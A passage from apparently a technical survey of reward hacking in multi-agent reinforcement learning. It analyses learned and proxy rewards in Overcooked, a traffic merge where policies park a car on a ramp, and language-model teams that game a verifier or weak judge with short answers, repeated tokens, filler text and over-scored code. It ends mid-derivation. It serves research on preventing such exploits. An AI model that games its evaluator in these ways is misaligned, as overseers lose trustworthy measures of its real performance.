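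Pure imitation does not explain the dataset results either, because it should work best on expert recordings alone, and the team trained on those scored only 3.36. One reason for the low score may be that offline training applies the penalty only to recorded steps. Expert recordings contain few unlikely actions, so the team has little chance to learn that such actions are penalized. This can't be the whole explanation, because MABCQ, which restricts agents to actions to which an imitation model assigns high probability, scored just 1.14 on the same data. MABCQ may have chosen badly among those actions because its reward was poor.

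Setting the learned reward to zero and keeping the penalty would directly test how much the learned reward contributes in Overcooked. The January 2025 version of the paper reports no such run in the main experiments or the appendix, so the contribution remains unknown.

### Joint and per-agent pessimism

The formula applies the penalty to the joint action, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the imitation model estimates joint probabilities or multiplies separate estimates for each agent. With separate estimates, the penalty has the same weakness as the per-robot divergence at the door. Zhang and colleagues cut off the penalty term at −10 so that it cannot outweigh everything else.

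Both details matter in the door game. Suppose the designers add the penalty to the additive learned reward, and the record contains each of the game's three pairs equally often, so each robot carries in a third of the recorded attempts. The table shows the resulting objective, with the highest value in each column in bold.

| Joint action | Joint, $\beta = 1$ | Per robot, $\beta = 1$ | Joint, $\beta = 10$ | Per robot, $\beta = 10$ |
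|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −2.51 | −2.23 | −11.41 | −9.52 |
| One carries, one holds | **−0.39** | −0.80 | −9.29 | −9.29 |
| Both carry | −7.17 | **0.63** | **−7.17** | **−7.17** |

Only the joint penalty with $\beta = 1$ leads to the right behaviour. The per-robot penalty treats both robots carrying at once as merely uncommon, since each robot often carries. The joint penalty also fails at $\beta = 10$, because any joint action with a probability below 37 per cent reaches the limit of −10. Pairs that make up a third of the record then receive the same penalty as a pair that never occurred. At $\beta = 100$ the threshold is about 90 per cent. A larger $\beta$ therefore doesn't always make the team more cautious. A larger $\beta$ worked in Overcooked, perhaps because in most states on the experts' route one joint action was much more common than all others.

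### Reward collapse and reward hacking

Reward hacking requires both a high proxy reward and a low true return. Teams trained on rewards learned from expert data had low true returns, but that alone doesn't show hacking. In Reference, the model trained only on expert data produced what Zhang and colleagues call a mode collapse, a reward signal with almost no useful information about what the team did. When a reward hardly distinguishes good behaviour from bad, the team has little to exploit, and its low return is a training failure caused by the poor reward.

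The Overcooked team without a penalty is a more plausible case of reward hacking. It may have found joint actions that are absent from the data and that the reward model overrates. Its value estimates may instead have been wrong even where the reward was right, which is a common problem in offline learning. The result for the seven-agent Spread team, which did worse than random play, is also ambiguous, because crowding around the landmarks could cause collisions under any reward. Separating these explanations would require comparing each finished team's proxy return with that of the experts, but Zhang and colleagues report only true returns for the finished teams.

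### Training without a separate reward model

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, remove the step in which a team maximises a frozen reward. They use the fact that a value function implies a reward,

$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $Q$ is the value of a joint action and $V$ the value of a state. Their method puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts $Q$ until the preferences are as probable as possible. Each agent then learns to copy its own recorded actions, with a weight of $\exp\big((Q - V)/\beta\big)$, so that actions from valuable joint actions count for more. Since the agents only copy recorded actions, they have less opportunity to exploit values that the model wrongly assigns to unseen ones.

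Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on battles from the game StarCraft II and on simulated robots. One baseline imitates all the preferred recordings without using a reward, a comparison the Overcooked study lacks. Another first learns a reward and then trains a team on it. The table gives win rates in per cent for some of the battles.

| Battle | Imitation | Reward model, then training | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
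| Corridor | 89.3 | 49.0 | 93.2 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Protoss, 20 against 20 | 39.8 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 24.8 |

The learned reward did better than imitation in all three battles with five agents on each side, and worse in all six where the team had 20 agents. Most results varied by 10 to 25 points, so small differences in a single row mean little, but the pattern suggests that a separate reward model becomes less useful as teams grow. O-MAPL had a higher average than imitation in all 19 battles.

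In the results above, the preferred recording was the one from the better dataset, such as "medium" over "poor", so people did not label these recordings either. A model can predict these labels by recognising the habits of the agents that produced the recording, the same kind of shortcut as the expert opening. When the language model GPT-4o instead chose the better recording from descriptions of the battle, O-MAPL's win rate rose in 18 of the 19 battles.

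O-MAPL does not solve the problem of independent choices, which reduced the return for the robots at the door by three quarters when each copied one demonstrator.

### Feedback on the team's current behaviour

An offline dataset may not contain the behaviour that training produces later, so *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses training up to five times and shows people videos of the current team. The agents are three cooks preparing a salad in another version of Overcooked. People comment in ordinary language, and a language model turns each comment into an additional reward by filling in a template. For instance, advice that the red chef should get the onion becomes a reward for being close to the onion.

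This added reward is easy to hack, because a chef could maximise it by standing beside the onion for the whole episode. To prevent this, M3HF keeps the known task reward in the mixture. After each round it also checks the team's return on the task, and reduces the weight of the newest comment if the return has not improved. On one salad task, feedback in several phases gave an average return of 102.7, compared with 43.1 for feedback given only at the start. A separate comparison on the same task gives 164.8 for M3HF, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. With parsed comments but no adjustment of the weights, the return was 68.7.

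When the comments wrongly praised a failing team and suggested no improvements, the return fell only slightly below that of the same algorithm without feedback. This robustness depends on a true reward that the designers can measure, so designers who learn a reward because they lack one cannot use the same check.

Mu and colleagues also collect new preferences during training, but without using the task reward. At regular intervals, each agent's expert compares 300 pairs of recent segments, and the algorithm uses the updated models to recalculate the rewards of stored experience. In Spread, the team trained this way learned slightly more slowly than one trained on the true reward and ended marginally lower. In Reference and in a task with a speaker and a listener, the two teams performed about equally well.

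The experts in these tests were rules that closely resembled the task. In Spread, for example, the rule scored distance to the landmarks and penalised collisions, as the true reward does. The method's proof also requires each expert to prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's true return. An expert who counts the boxes robot A carries would violate this condition by approving of A carrying at the door even when B is carrying too. Adding the agents' rewards requires the further assumption that one agent's gain always exceeds its teammates' combined losses.

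Mu and colleagues encourage this with an extra training term that penalises the reward models when an expert's preferred segment has a lower total reward. They also show that if each agent's learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r$ everywhere, no agent can gain more than $2n\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. For three agents and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, an error of 0.01 allows a gain of up to 6. The error limit must hold even for joint actions that no expert has compared, so the bound requires nearly uniform coverage.

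## Traffic control with average speed as the reward

In the preference experiments, it was often hard to tell whether a team had exploited its reward or had learned badly. The difference is clearer in a simulated highway merge, where the proxy reward rises while the true reward collapses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this merge using Flow, a traffic simulator for reinforcement learning.

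Most cars in the simulation follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. They go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car ahead. A trained policy drives a few autonomous vehicles. It observes the position and speed of each of these vehicles and of the cars directly in front and behind, and it sets each vehicle's acceleration. Cars from an on-ramp have to merge into the highway traffic. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration, and one of the proxies replaces commute time with the average speed of the cars.

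Policies with small neural networks learn to merge, which slows highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stop the autonomous vehicles on the ramp, so the people in them, and in any cars queuing behind them, never arrive. This raises the average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to brake for merging traffic.

The two measures can give different results. In an invented example, nineteen cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 3 km to drive, and the highway traffic leaves no gap for the ramp car to merge.

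| Ramp car | Highway cars | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges and drives at 15 m/s | 25 m/s | 24.5 m/s | 124 s |
| Still stopped after an hour | 30 m/s | 28.5 m/s | 275 s and rising |

With twenty cars, one stopped car lowers the average speed by at most one twentieth, however long it waits. But its commute time has no upper limit, and each extra hour it waits adds three minutes to the average commute.

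### One policy for all the trained vehicles

Pan and colleagues wrote the proxy by hand, so the merge example provides no evidence about how errors get into a learned reward. It does show what can happen once an error is there, since a training algorithm receives only numbers from either kind of reward. A reward model fitted to recordings of ordinary traffic could easily have the same flaw, because in such recordings high speeds and short commutes go together and drivers rarely park on a ramp.

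The trained vehicles also count as one agent, because a single policy sets all their accelerations. The theorem on unhackable proxies and the geometric account of Goodhart's law both cover this single-agent case. The merge therefore provides no evidence about how credit assignment or separate learning would change the outcome.

Still, the hack doesn't depend on central control. One car can exploit the reward alone, whereas two robots had to carry at once to exploit the reward at the spring-loaded door. In the invented traffic example, the shared reward rises from 24.5 to 28.5 if one car stops while all the others drive as before. Independent agents that share this reward would therefore have an incentive to learn the same hack, although the traffic experiments described here do not test such agents.

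### An earlier blocking trick at a roundabout

Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, had already met a similar trick in Flow. They trained two autonomous vehicles, each leading a short line of simulated human drivers towards a roundabout, one from the north and one from the west. Again a single policy chose both accelerations. The hand-written reward at each step was

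$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - v_{\max})^2}}{v_{\max}\sqrt{n}} - 1.5\,n_{\text{stopped}} - n_{\text{slow}},$$

where $v_i$ is the speed of car $i$, $n$ the number of cars in the simulation, $n_{\text{stopped}}$ the number standing still and $n_{\text{slow}}$ the number moving at 0.3 m/s or less.

Jang and colleagues added the last two terms because, without them, the policy blocked one entrance and traffic on the other route ran extremely fast. Cars that had not yet entered the simulation did not count towards the reward, so holding them back did not reduce it.

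The squares in the speed term give some protection against blocking, because one stationary car lowers the reward sharply. With a maximum speed of 30 m/s, the speed term in the invented example above would be 0.80 for merging and 0.78 for stopping, which reverses the ranking by average speed. This did not help at the roundabout, because most of the delayed cars were not measured. The penalties, which could be added only after someone noticed the blocking, work by penalizing the blocking car itself. Both apply to a stationary car and together subtract 2.5 from the reward per step, while perfect traffic adds only 1.

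With the penalties in place, the policy learned ramp metering, a standard technique in which one stream of traffic slows down so that another can pass. The western vehicle held back its line of cars until the northern cars had merged. Jang and colleagues then ran the policy on model cars in a 1:25 scale city. Compared with cars that all followed the human driving model, the version trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut the average travel time by 5 per cent and the longest by 22 per cent. But the average speed also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23 m/s, so the trained team would have ranked below ordinary traffic on that measure despite its shorter travel times. These figures come from three trials with the trained policy and only one without it.

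### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four environments: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They sort the errors into three types. In a misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as measuring congestion by speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The roundabout reward fits this third type because it ignored cars waiting to enter.

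The table shows the four traffic proxies.

| Proxy | Type of error | True reward falls | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | no | no |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | yes | yes |
| Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | yes | yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | yes | yes |

The last two columns show what happened as Pan and colleagues made the policies more capable, mainly by increasing the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In the other environments, the true reward fell for two of the five proxies, one that ignored the political cost of pandemic restrictions and one that ignored the cost of a diabetes treatment. In total, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Four of these failures, including all three in traffic, came with what Pan and colleagues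 call a phase transition. At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumps, the true reward drops and the policy begins to behave in a qualitatively different way.

Such a change can be abrupt because a car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp. Designers who test small networks and see merging become slightly smoother would expect further improvement, with no sign that a larger network will keep the car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues therefore propose detecting anomalous policies by comparing them with a trusted one.

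Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the experiments also varied other factors. One traffic experiment kept the network the same but rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. The experiments also show that an imperfect proxy can be harmless. Penalising acceleration too little did no damage in traffic, and in the Atari game, a proxy that rewarded survival and penalised shooting mostly produced policies that flew better and also scored more points.

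### Correlation under a base policy

Average speed is a natural choice of reward because in ordinary traffic it really does go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this observation into a definition. It starts from a base policy, which stands for the behaviour that the designers had in mind. For traffic, they use a policy based on a common model of human driving. Let $P$ be the proxy reward and $T$ the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

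$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[P(s,a)\,T(s,a)\big] = r > 0.$$

Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is much less strict than unhackability, which almost no useful proxy satisfies. It also covers learned rewards, because designers usually fit a reward to behaviour recorded from some policy, and a model that predicts well on that behaviour will be correlated with the true reward there. The proxy may be wrong by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

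Whether a reward counts as a proxy in this sense depends on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the true reward under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over runs of their own trained agents. For average speed at the merge, it was negative, the only negative correlation in the environments they tested.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the gain in $P$ when the trained policy replaces the base policy, and let $\eta$ be the occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the trained policy's occupancy has moved:

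$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\eta^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\eta^{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain in } T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The inequality follows from writing the proxy as $P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is uncorrelated with the true reward $T$ under the base policy. A policy can raise $P$ by raising $T$ or $Z$. The average of $Z$ can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any gain in $P$ beyond what that change can produce must come from $T$.

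Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and that training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.5, the true reward has risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. For a policy that parks on the ramp forever, which human drivers hardly ever do, $\chi^2$ is so large that the bound is useless. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. According to the theory, the penalty should be weaker when the correlation is higher.

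### Why the penalty is on occupancy

The penalty commonly used for language models compares action probabilities at each step. On a ramp, this can miss the problem. Suppose a human driver stopped at the end of the ramp has a 0.2 probability of moving off each second, and so waits five seconds on average. A car that never moves off has a KL divergence from this driver of $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, each second. This value doesn't depend on how often human drivers are stationary.

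The occupancy measure also records where the car ends up. If human drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on the ramp and the trained car spends all of its time there, the chi-squared divergence of the car's position is 99. If the human drivers spend only 0.01 per cent, it is 9,999. Small changes in action probabilities can add up to a completely different situation, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing action probabilities is the same as penalizing the occupancy measure.

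Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example of catastrophic Goodhart, the KL divergence shrank to zero, but the chi-squared divergence stayed at about 100.

If the agents were independent, the designers would still have to measure the occupancy of joint actions, for the same reason as with the KL penalty in the door example. This problem doesn't arise in the traffic experiments because one policy drives all the vehicles.

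There is no formula for computing the occupancy divergence directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator that compares the trained policy with the base policy. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

### Traffic results by method

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty from five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward in traffic, in thousands, and the standard deviation across seeds.

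| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | 22.6 |
| Penalty on states, chi-squared | −2.18 | 0.38 |
| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on states and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | 0.05 |
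| True reward | −0.93 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the result was 25 times worse than human-like driving. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The two penalties on actions alone closed 70 to 73 per cent, so in traffic they prevented hacking well enough, although they do not guarantee it. Their weakness is clearer in insulin dosing, where the better of the two left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the penalty on states and actions greatly improved the outcome.

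Penalising states alone was unreliable. With chi-squared divergence, it barely improved on the base policy. With KL divergence, the median was good, but the spread was so large that at least one run must have performed very badly. The poor results may be because the guarantee for this version holds only when the reward doesn't depend on the action, and the traffic reward includes acceleration.

All these figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Designers who have only the proxy could not make that choice. The formula for the right strength does not solve this problem, because it contains $r$, which also can't be measured without the true reward.

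### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption that the proxy itself is the thing to maximise. They consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has a formula. In the standardised units used above, the policy's guaranteed gain is

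$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Unlike the earlier bound, this one subtracts $g^2$, because part of the policy's shift in behaviour raises the proxy and only the rest can lower the true reward through its unknown part. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.5$, the guaranteed gain is 0.38, compared with 0.33 before.

The two bounds nevertheless become positive at the same point, when $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. The robust version therefore gives a larger guarantee for policies that already have one, but it doesn't certify any more policies as improvements. The condition is hard to meet when the correlation is low. Liu and colleagues used $r = 0.3$ for traffic, which requires $g$ to be at least 95 per cent of its maximum, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

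Liu and colleagues chose $r = 0.3$ by training a policy for each of several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but it multiplies the number of training runs, and they acknowledge that no principled way to pick $r$ exists yet. They used 0.7 for the pandemic task and 0.9 for the insulin task.

A linear variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Designers can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy is most likely to neglect or exploit. With $d$ features, the calculation needs memory proportional to $d^2$ and time proportional to $d^3$, so it takes eight times as long when the number of features doubles. Both versions update the discriminator far more often than the original ORPO.

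The robust policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on 1,000 random weightings of the features at each level of correlation. In traffic, the general version had the highest average return and the least variation over a wide range of levels. The linear version did best near 0.3, the level they had trained it for.

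Part of the improvement comes from the discriminator. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same extra discriminator training, its worst-case return also rose, and it spent much less time in situations that the base policy never visits. A method that trains for worst-case return would also be expected to improve it. The evaluation excludes runs that enter situations the base policy never visits, and reports separately how much time each policy spends in them. An endless stop on the ramp could involve such situations, so the worst-case figures alone provide little evidence of whether a policy does this.

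### When people might want a car to wait

All of these methods assume that stopping on the ramp is wrong. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the same traffic environment with two alternative true rewards. One is average speed, and the other combines speed with safe distances and smooth driving. Under the average-speed reward, a car that speeds up highway traffic by blocking the ramp is behaving as intended.

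Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to learn rewards without running any policy in the environment. In their method, language models propose a few measurable features, a labeller compares invented outcomes described by those features, and the algorithm fits a weight for each feature. In some experiments, the labeller is a language model given a written description of the goal. Another language model wrote these descriptions from a summary of the true reward, to imitate what a careful person might say.

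Under the description for average speed, one autonomous vehicle may "wait a moment on the ramp" if this prevents a jam on the highway, and slowing one car is right if ten others can keep their speed. The designers' vehicles are also supposed to avoid situations in which cars are stuck or crawling, but the average-speed reward includes no such rule. The hack of parking a car for an hour would therefore satisfy the reward but violate the description meant to express it.

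This disagreement is hardly visible in the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 recorded runs by the learned and the true reward and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For average speed, their method scored 0.95 when given the written description, and a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same text scored 0.94. For the combined goal, the scores were −0.03 and 0.27. Average speed was thus the easiest goal to describe and recover, but it allows vehicles to stop indefinitely. The study did not train policies on the learned rewards, so it doesn't show how a team trained on them would behave.

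Whether waiting is a good outcome depends on how long the ramp car waits. In the invented merge, suppose it waits for a gap while the highway runs at 30 m/s. The average commute is then shorter than with an immediate merge as long as the ramp car's whole trip takes less than 580 seconds. A wait of a few minutes would therefore improve average commute time as well as average speed, much like the metering at the roundabout. Even that wait might be unacceptable if the goal were to limit the longest individual delay.

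In their insulin experiments, Pan and colleagues take the perspective of a patient with little money, so the cost of treatment is the true reward and health risk is the proxy. Their larger policies reduce the risk by giving more insulin, which costs more, and this counts as misalignment. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the two rewards, with the patient's health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, so spending more on insulin to keep the patient healthy is the intended behaviour and saving money at the expense of health is the hack.

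## A team of language models trained on a weaker model's scores

Experiments with language models resemble a team with a learned reward more closely than the traffic experiments do, because several models train together and another model scores their work to provide the reward. If the task is mathematics or programming, researchers can also check the team's work against correct answers or tests that they keep out of training.

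### Training a discussion on a verifier's scores

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve problems by discussion. Each model first answers alone. In later turns, it reads all the earlier answers and gives a new one. A majority vote over the last answers determines the team's answer. The tasks were solving mathematical word problems and judging whether one statement follows from another.

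The reward comes from a verifier, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. To train it for mathematics, Park and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each of 7,463 problems and selected 20 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. The verifier correctly classified 91 per cent of mathematical solutions and 92 per cent of language answers. It was built on the same base model as most of the agents, with about 3 billion parameters, so it was no weaker than they were. The agents were trained on different problems from the verifier to make them less likely to overfit to it.

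Let $V_{t,i}$ be the verifier's score for agent $i$'s answer in turn $t$, with $A$ agents and $T$ turns. The paper's main reward for that answer is the expected value of

$$R_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}}\Big(V_{t,i} + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}V_{k,j}\Big).$$

The reward for an answer averages its own score with the whole team's scores in later turns. With three turns and $\gamma = 1$, a first answer that scores 0.2 receives a reward of 0.63 if the team averages 0.8 and 0.9 in the next two turns. An agent can therefore gain from a wrong answer that helps the others. The agents' rewards overlap but are not identical, so this is not strictly a shared reward. A simpler version counts only the agent's own later scores, and this is the version listed in the paper's training settings.

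The models learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes text more probable if it scored higher than expected and limits the size of each change. All the models train at once because training with a fixed partner can discourage cooperation. In a simplified two-turn game, suppose a conventional answer is right with probability 0.6 and an exploratory one with probability 0.3, but both agents are certain to be right in the second turn if both explored in the first. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the partner explores at least 75 per cent of the time.

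The table shows the percentage of correct majority votes when teams trained on one task worked on the other.

| Test and team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics, trained on language | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Language, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Language, trained on mathematics | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Discussion helped the trained teams but eventually hurt the untrained ones. Models trained and tested on the same task did no better than before when they answered alone, so the improvement comes from the discussion. It may not come from better arguments, because the prompt for each later turn lists the verifier's scores for the earlier answers, and a model could improve just by learning to follow the highest score. When Park and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best recorded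 discussions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in both later turns.

### How the agents exploited the verifier

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without reasoning better, and Park and colleagues patched these exploits one at a time.

| Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Very short answers with too little reasoning | Penalty for fewer than 50 tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Meaningless text that reached the required length, on the language task only | A separate prompt that checks whether the answer contains reasoning |
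| The same token several times in a row | Penalty of 10 for more than three repeats |
| Extra text after the final answer | Penalty for anything after the answer |

The verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 10 outweighs any gain from repetition. The length rule worked less well because the models sometimes avoided it by ending their text with a different marker. As with the roundabout penalties, the designers had to notice each exploit before they could add a rule against it.

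Park and colleagues report that the remedies made such tricks much rarer, but give no rates. True accuracy rose with training, so the tricks did not displace correct answers. A printed exchange between two trained models suggests that the scores were still uneven. Both correctly answer that a flag has eight rows of five stars, but one answer scores 0.22 and the other 0.90, even though the higher-scoring answer contains the line "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion". The answers came from different base models, which may have had different verifiers, and a single exchange is weak evidence. The paper does not compare the team with a single model trained on the same verifier, so it doesn't show whether working as a team made exploitation more likely.

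### Three programmers and a weaker judge

A 2026 Stanford course project, Andrew Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, measures how far the score is from the truth. Park, who is not an author of MAPoRL, trained teams of three language models to write short programs. Each agent has 8 billion parameters and its own small set of trainable weights. The agents take turns discussing the problem or submitting code in a group chat that lasts at most eight turns.

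A fixed judge model with 3 billion parameters reads the discussion and the code and returns a score between 0 and 1. It has no access to the tests. A separate program runs the real tests, and Park records the results but does not use them in training. The judge's score is the proxy reward, and the test pass rate is the true reward. The over-reward gap is the score minus the pass rate.

For each of 200 training tasks, the team makes a group of four attempts. The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), computes an advantage for each attempt,

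$$\hat A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. It makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Park varied only the credit each agent receives. With a shared reward, every agent's credit is the team's score $r$. With counterfactual credit, it is $r - \tilde r_i$, where $\tilde r_i$ is the score after the algorithm resamples agent $i$'s contribution and keeps the others' fixed. With separate grades, the judge scores each agent's contribution separately. The baseline is a single agent trained in the same way. The table gives results on 50 new tasks after 240 training steps, averaged over five random seeds, with the standard error after each figure.

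| Training | True pass rate | Judge's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The two teams the judge scored highest solved fewer problems than the team with counterfactual credit, the pattern one would expect from reward hacking.

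The experiment doesn't show that teams hack more than single agents. The gap is 0.09 wider for the team with a shared reward than for the single agent, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11. The contrast with counterfactual credit is better supported, at 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.09 for the shared reward and 0.05 for separate grades. The project has not been peer reviewed and covers one pair of models on one kind of task. The standard errors reflect only variation between seeds. With 50 tasks and a pass rate near one half, the choice of tasks adds about 7 percentage points of uncertainty to each pass rate, though this affects comparisons between teams less because they all face the same tasks.

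Park concludes that separate grades widen the gap, but at step 240 the gap is the same with separate grades as with a shared reward. He also reports that the effect of the credit rule grows with training, but the difference in gap between the teams trained with counterfactual credit and separate grades hardly changed, from 0.21 at step 120 to 0.22 at step 240. Over those steps, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with separate grades.

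### What the judge rewards

Almost all of the judge's errors were scores that were too high. Over all 1,000 evaluations, programs that failed the tests scored 0.61 on average and programs that passed scored 0.73. The judge gave at least 0.5 to a failing program in 40.5 per cent of evaluations, and less than 0.5 to a passing one in only 1.3 per cent. About half of all programs failed, so roughly four in five failing programs got at least 0.5. One of them counted how often a piece of text occurs in another but missed overlapping matches, and still scored 0.8. Some of this generosity comes from the tests on the new tasks, which count a program with one flaw as a complete failure. The 0.9 that the judge gave to a malformed single line of code is harder to justify.

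A judge like this gives too high a score to any team that fails often, even if training has not taught the team to exploit it. With scores of 0.61 for failure and 0.73 for success, a team that solves half the problems has a gap of 0.17 before it has ever trained on the judge. Park reports results on the new tasks only for steps 120 and 240, so it is unclear how much of the 0.25 gap was there from the start. His stronger evidence of hacking comes from the second half of training. Pass rates on the training tasks rose over the whole run, by 15 percentage points with a shared reward and by 13 with counterfactual credit. But between steps 120 and 240, no team improved on the new tasks, and the single agent and the shared-reward team got worse.

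The judge can still be inaccurate when the gap is only 0.03. If the 60 per cent of programs that pass still score 0.73 under counterfactual credit, an overall average of 0.63 implies that the 40 per cent that fail score about 0.48. The judge then scores working programs too low and failing ones too high, and the two errors nearly cancel in the average.

Park also looked for simpler explanations. Replacing one trained agent in a team with its untrained version changed the judge's score by at most 0.03, so no team depended on a single member. A simple text classifier, given only the discussion, predicted whether an episode belonged to the half with the larger gaps with 67 to 74 per cent accuracy. This suggests that the judge responds to wording, although the classifier may also have relied on vocabulary typical of hard tasks. It was about as accurate for the team with the small gap as for the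 others.

### Difference rewards and counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit has its origin in difference rewards, which compare what the team received with what it would have received if one agent had done something else:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as standing still. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s actual action, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

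The default action can be hard to choose, and computing the comparison usually takes an extra simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA, the model for Park's rule. They train one network to estimate the return $Q$ of any joint action and compare it with the average over the agent's own possible actions:

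$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

The subtracted average is a baseline. As Amato explains, learning from sampled rewards is noisy, and a baseline can reduce the noise without biasing the result as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The reason is short. Training changes a policy in the direction $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)$, weighted by the credit for action $a_i$. For a baseline $b$, the average contribution is

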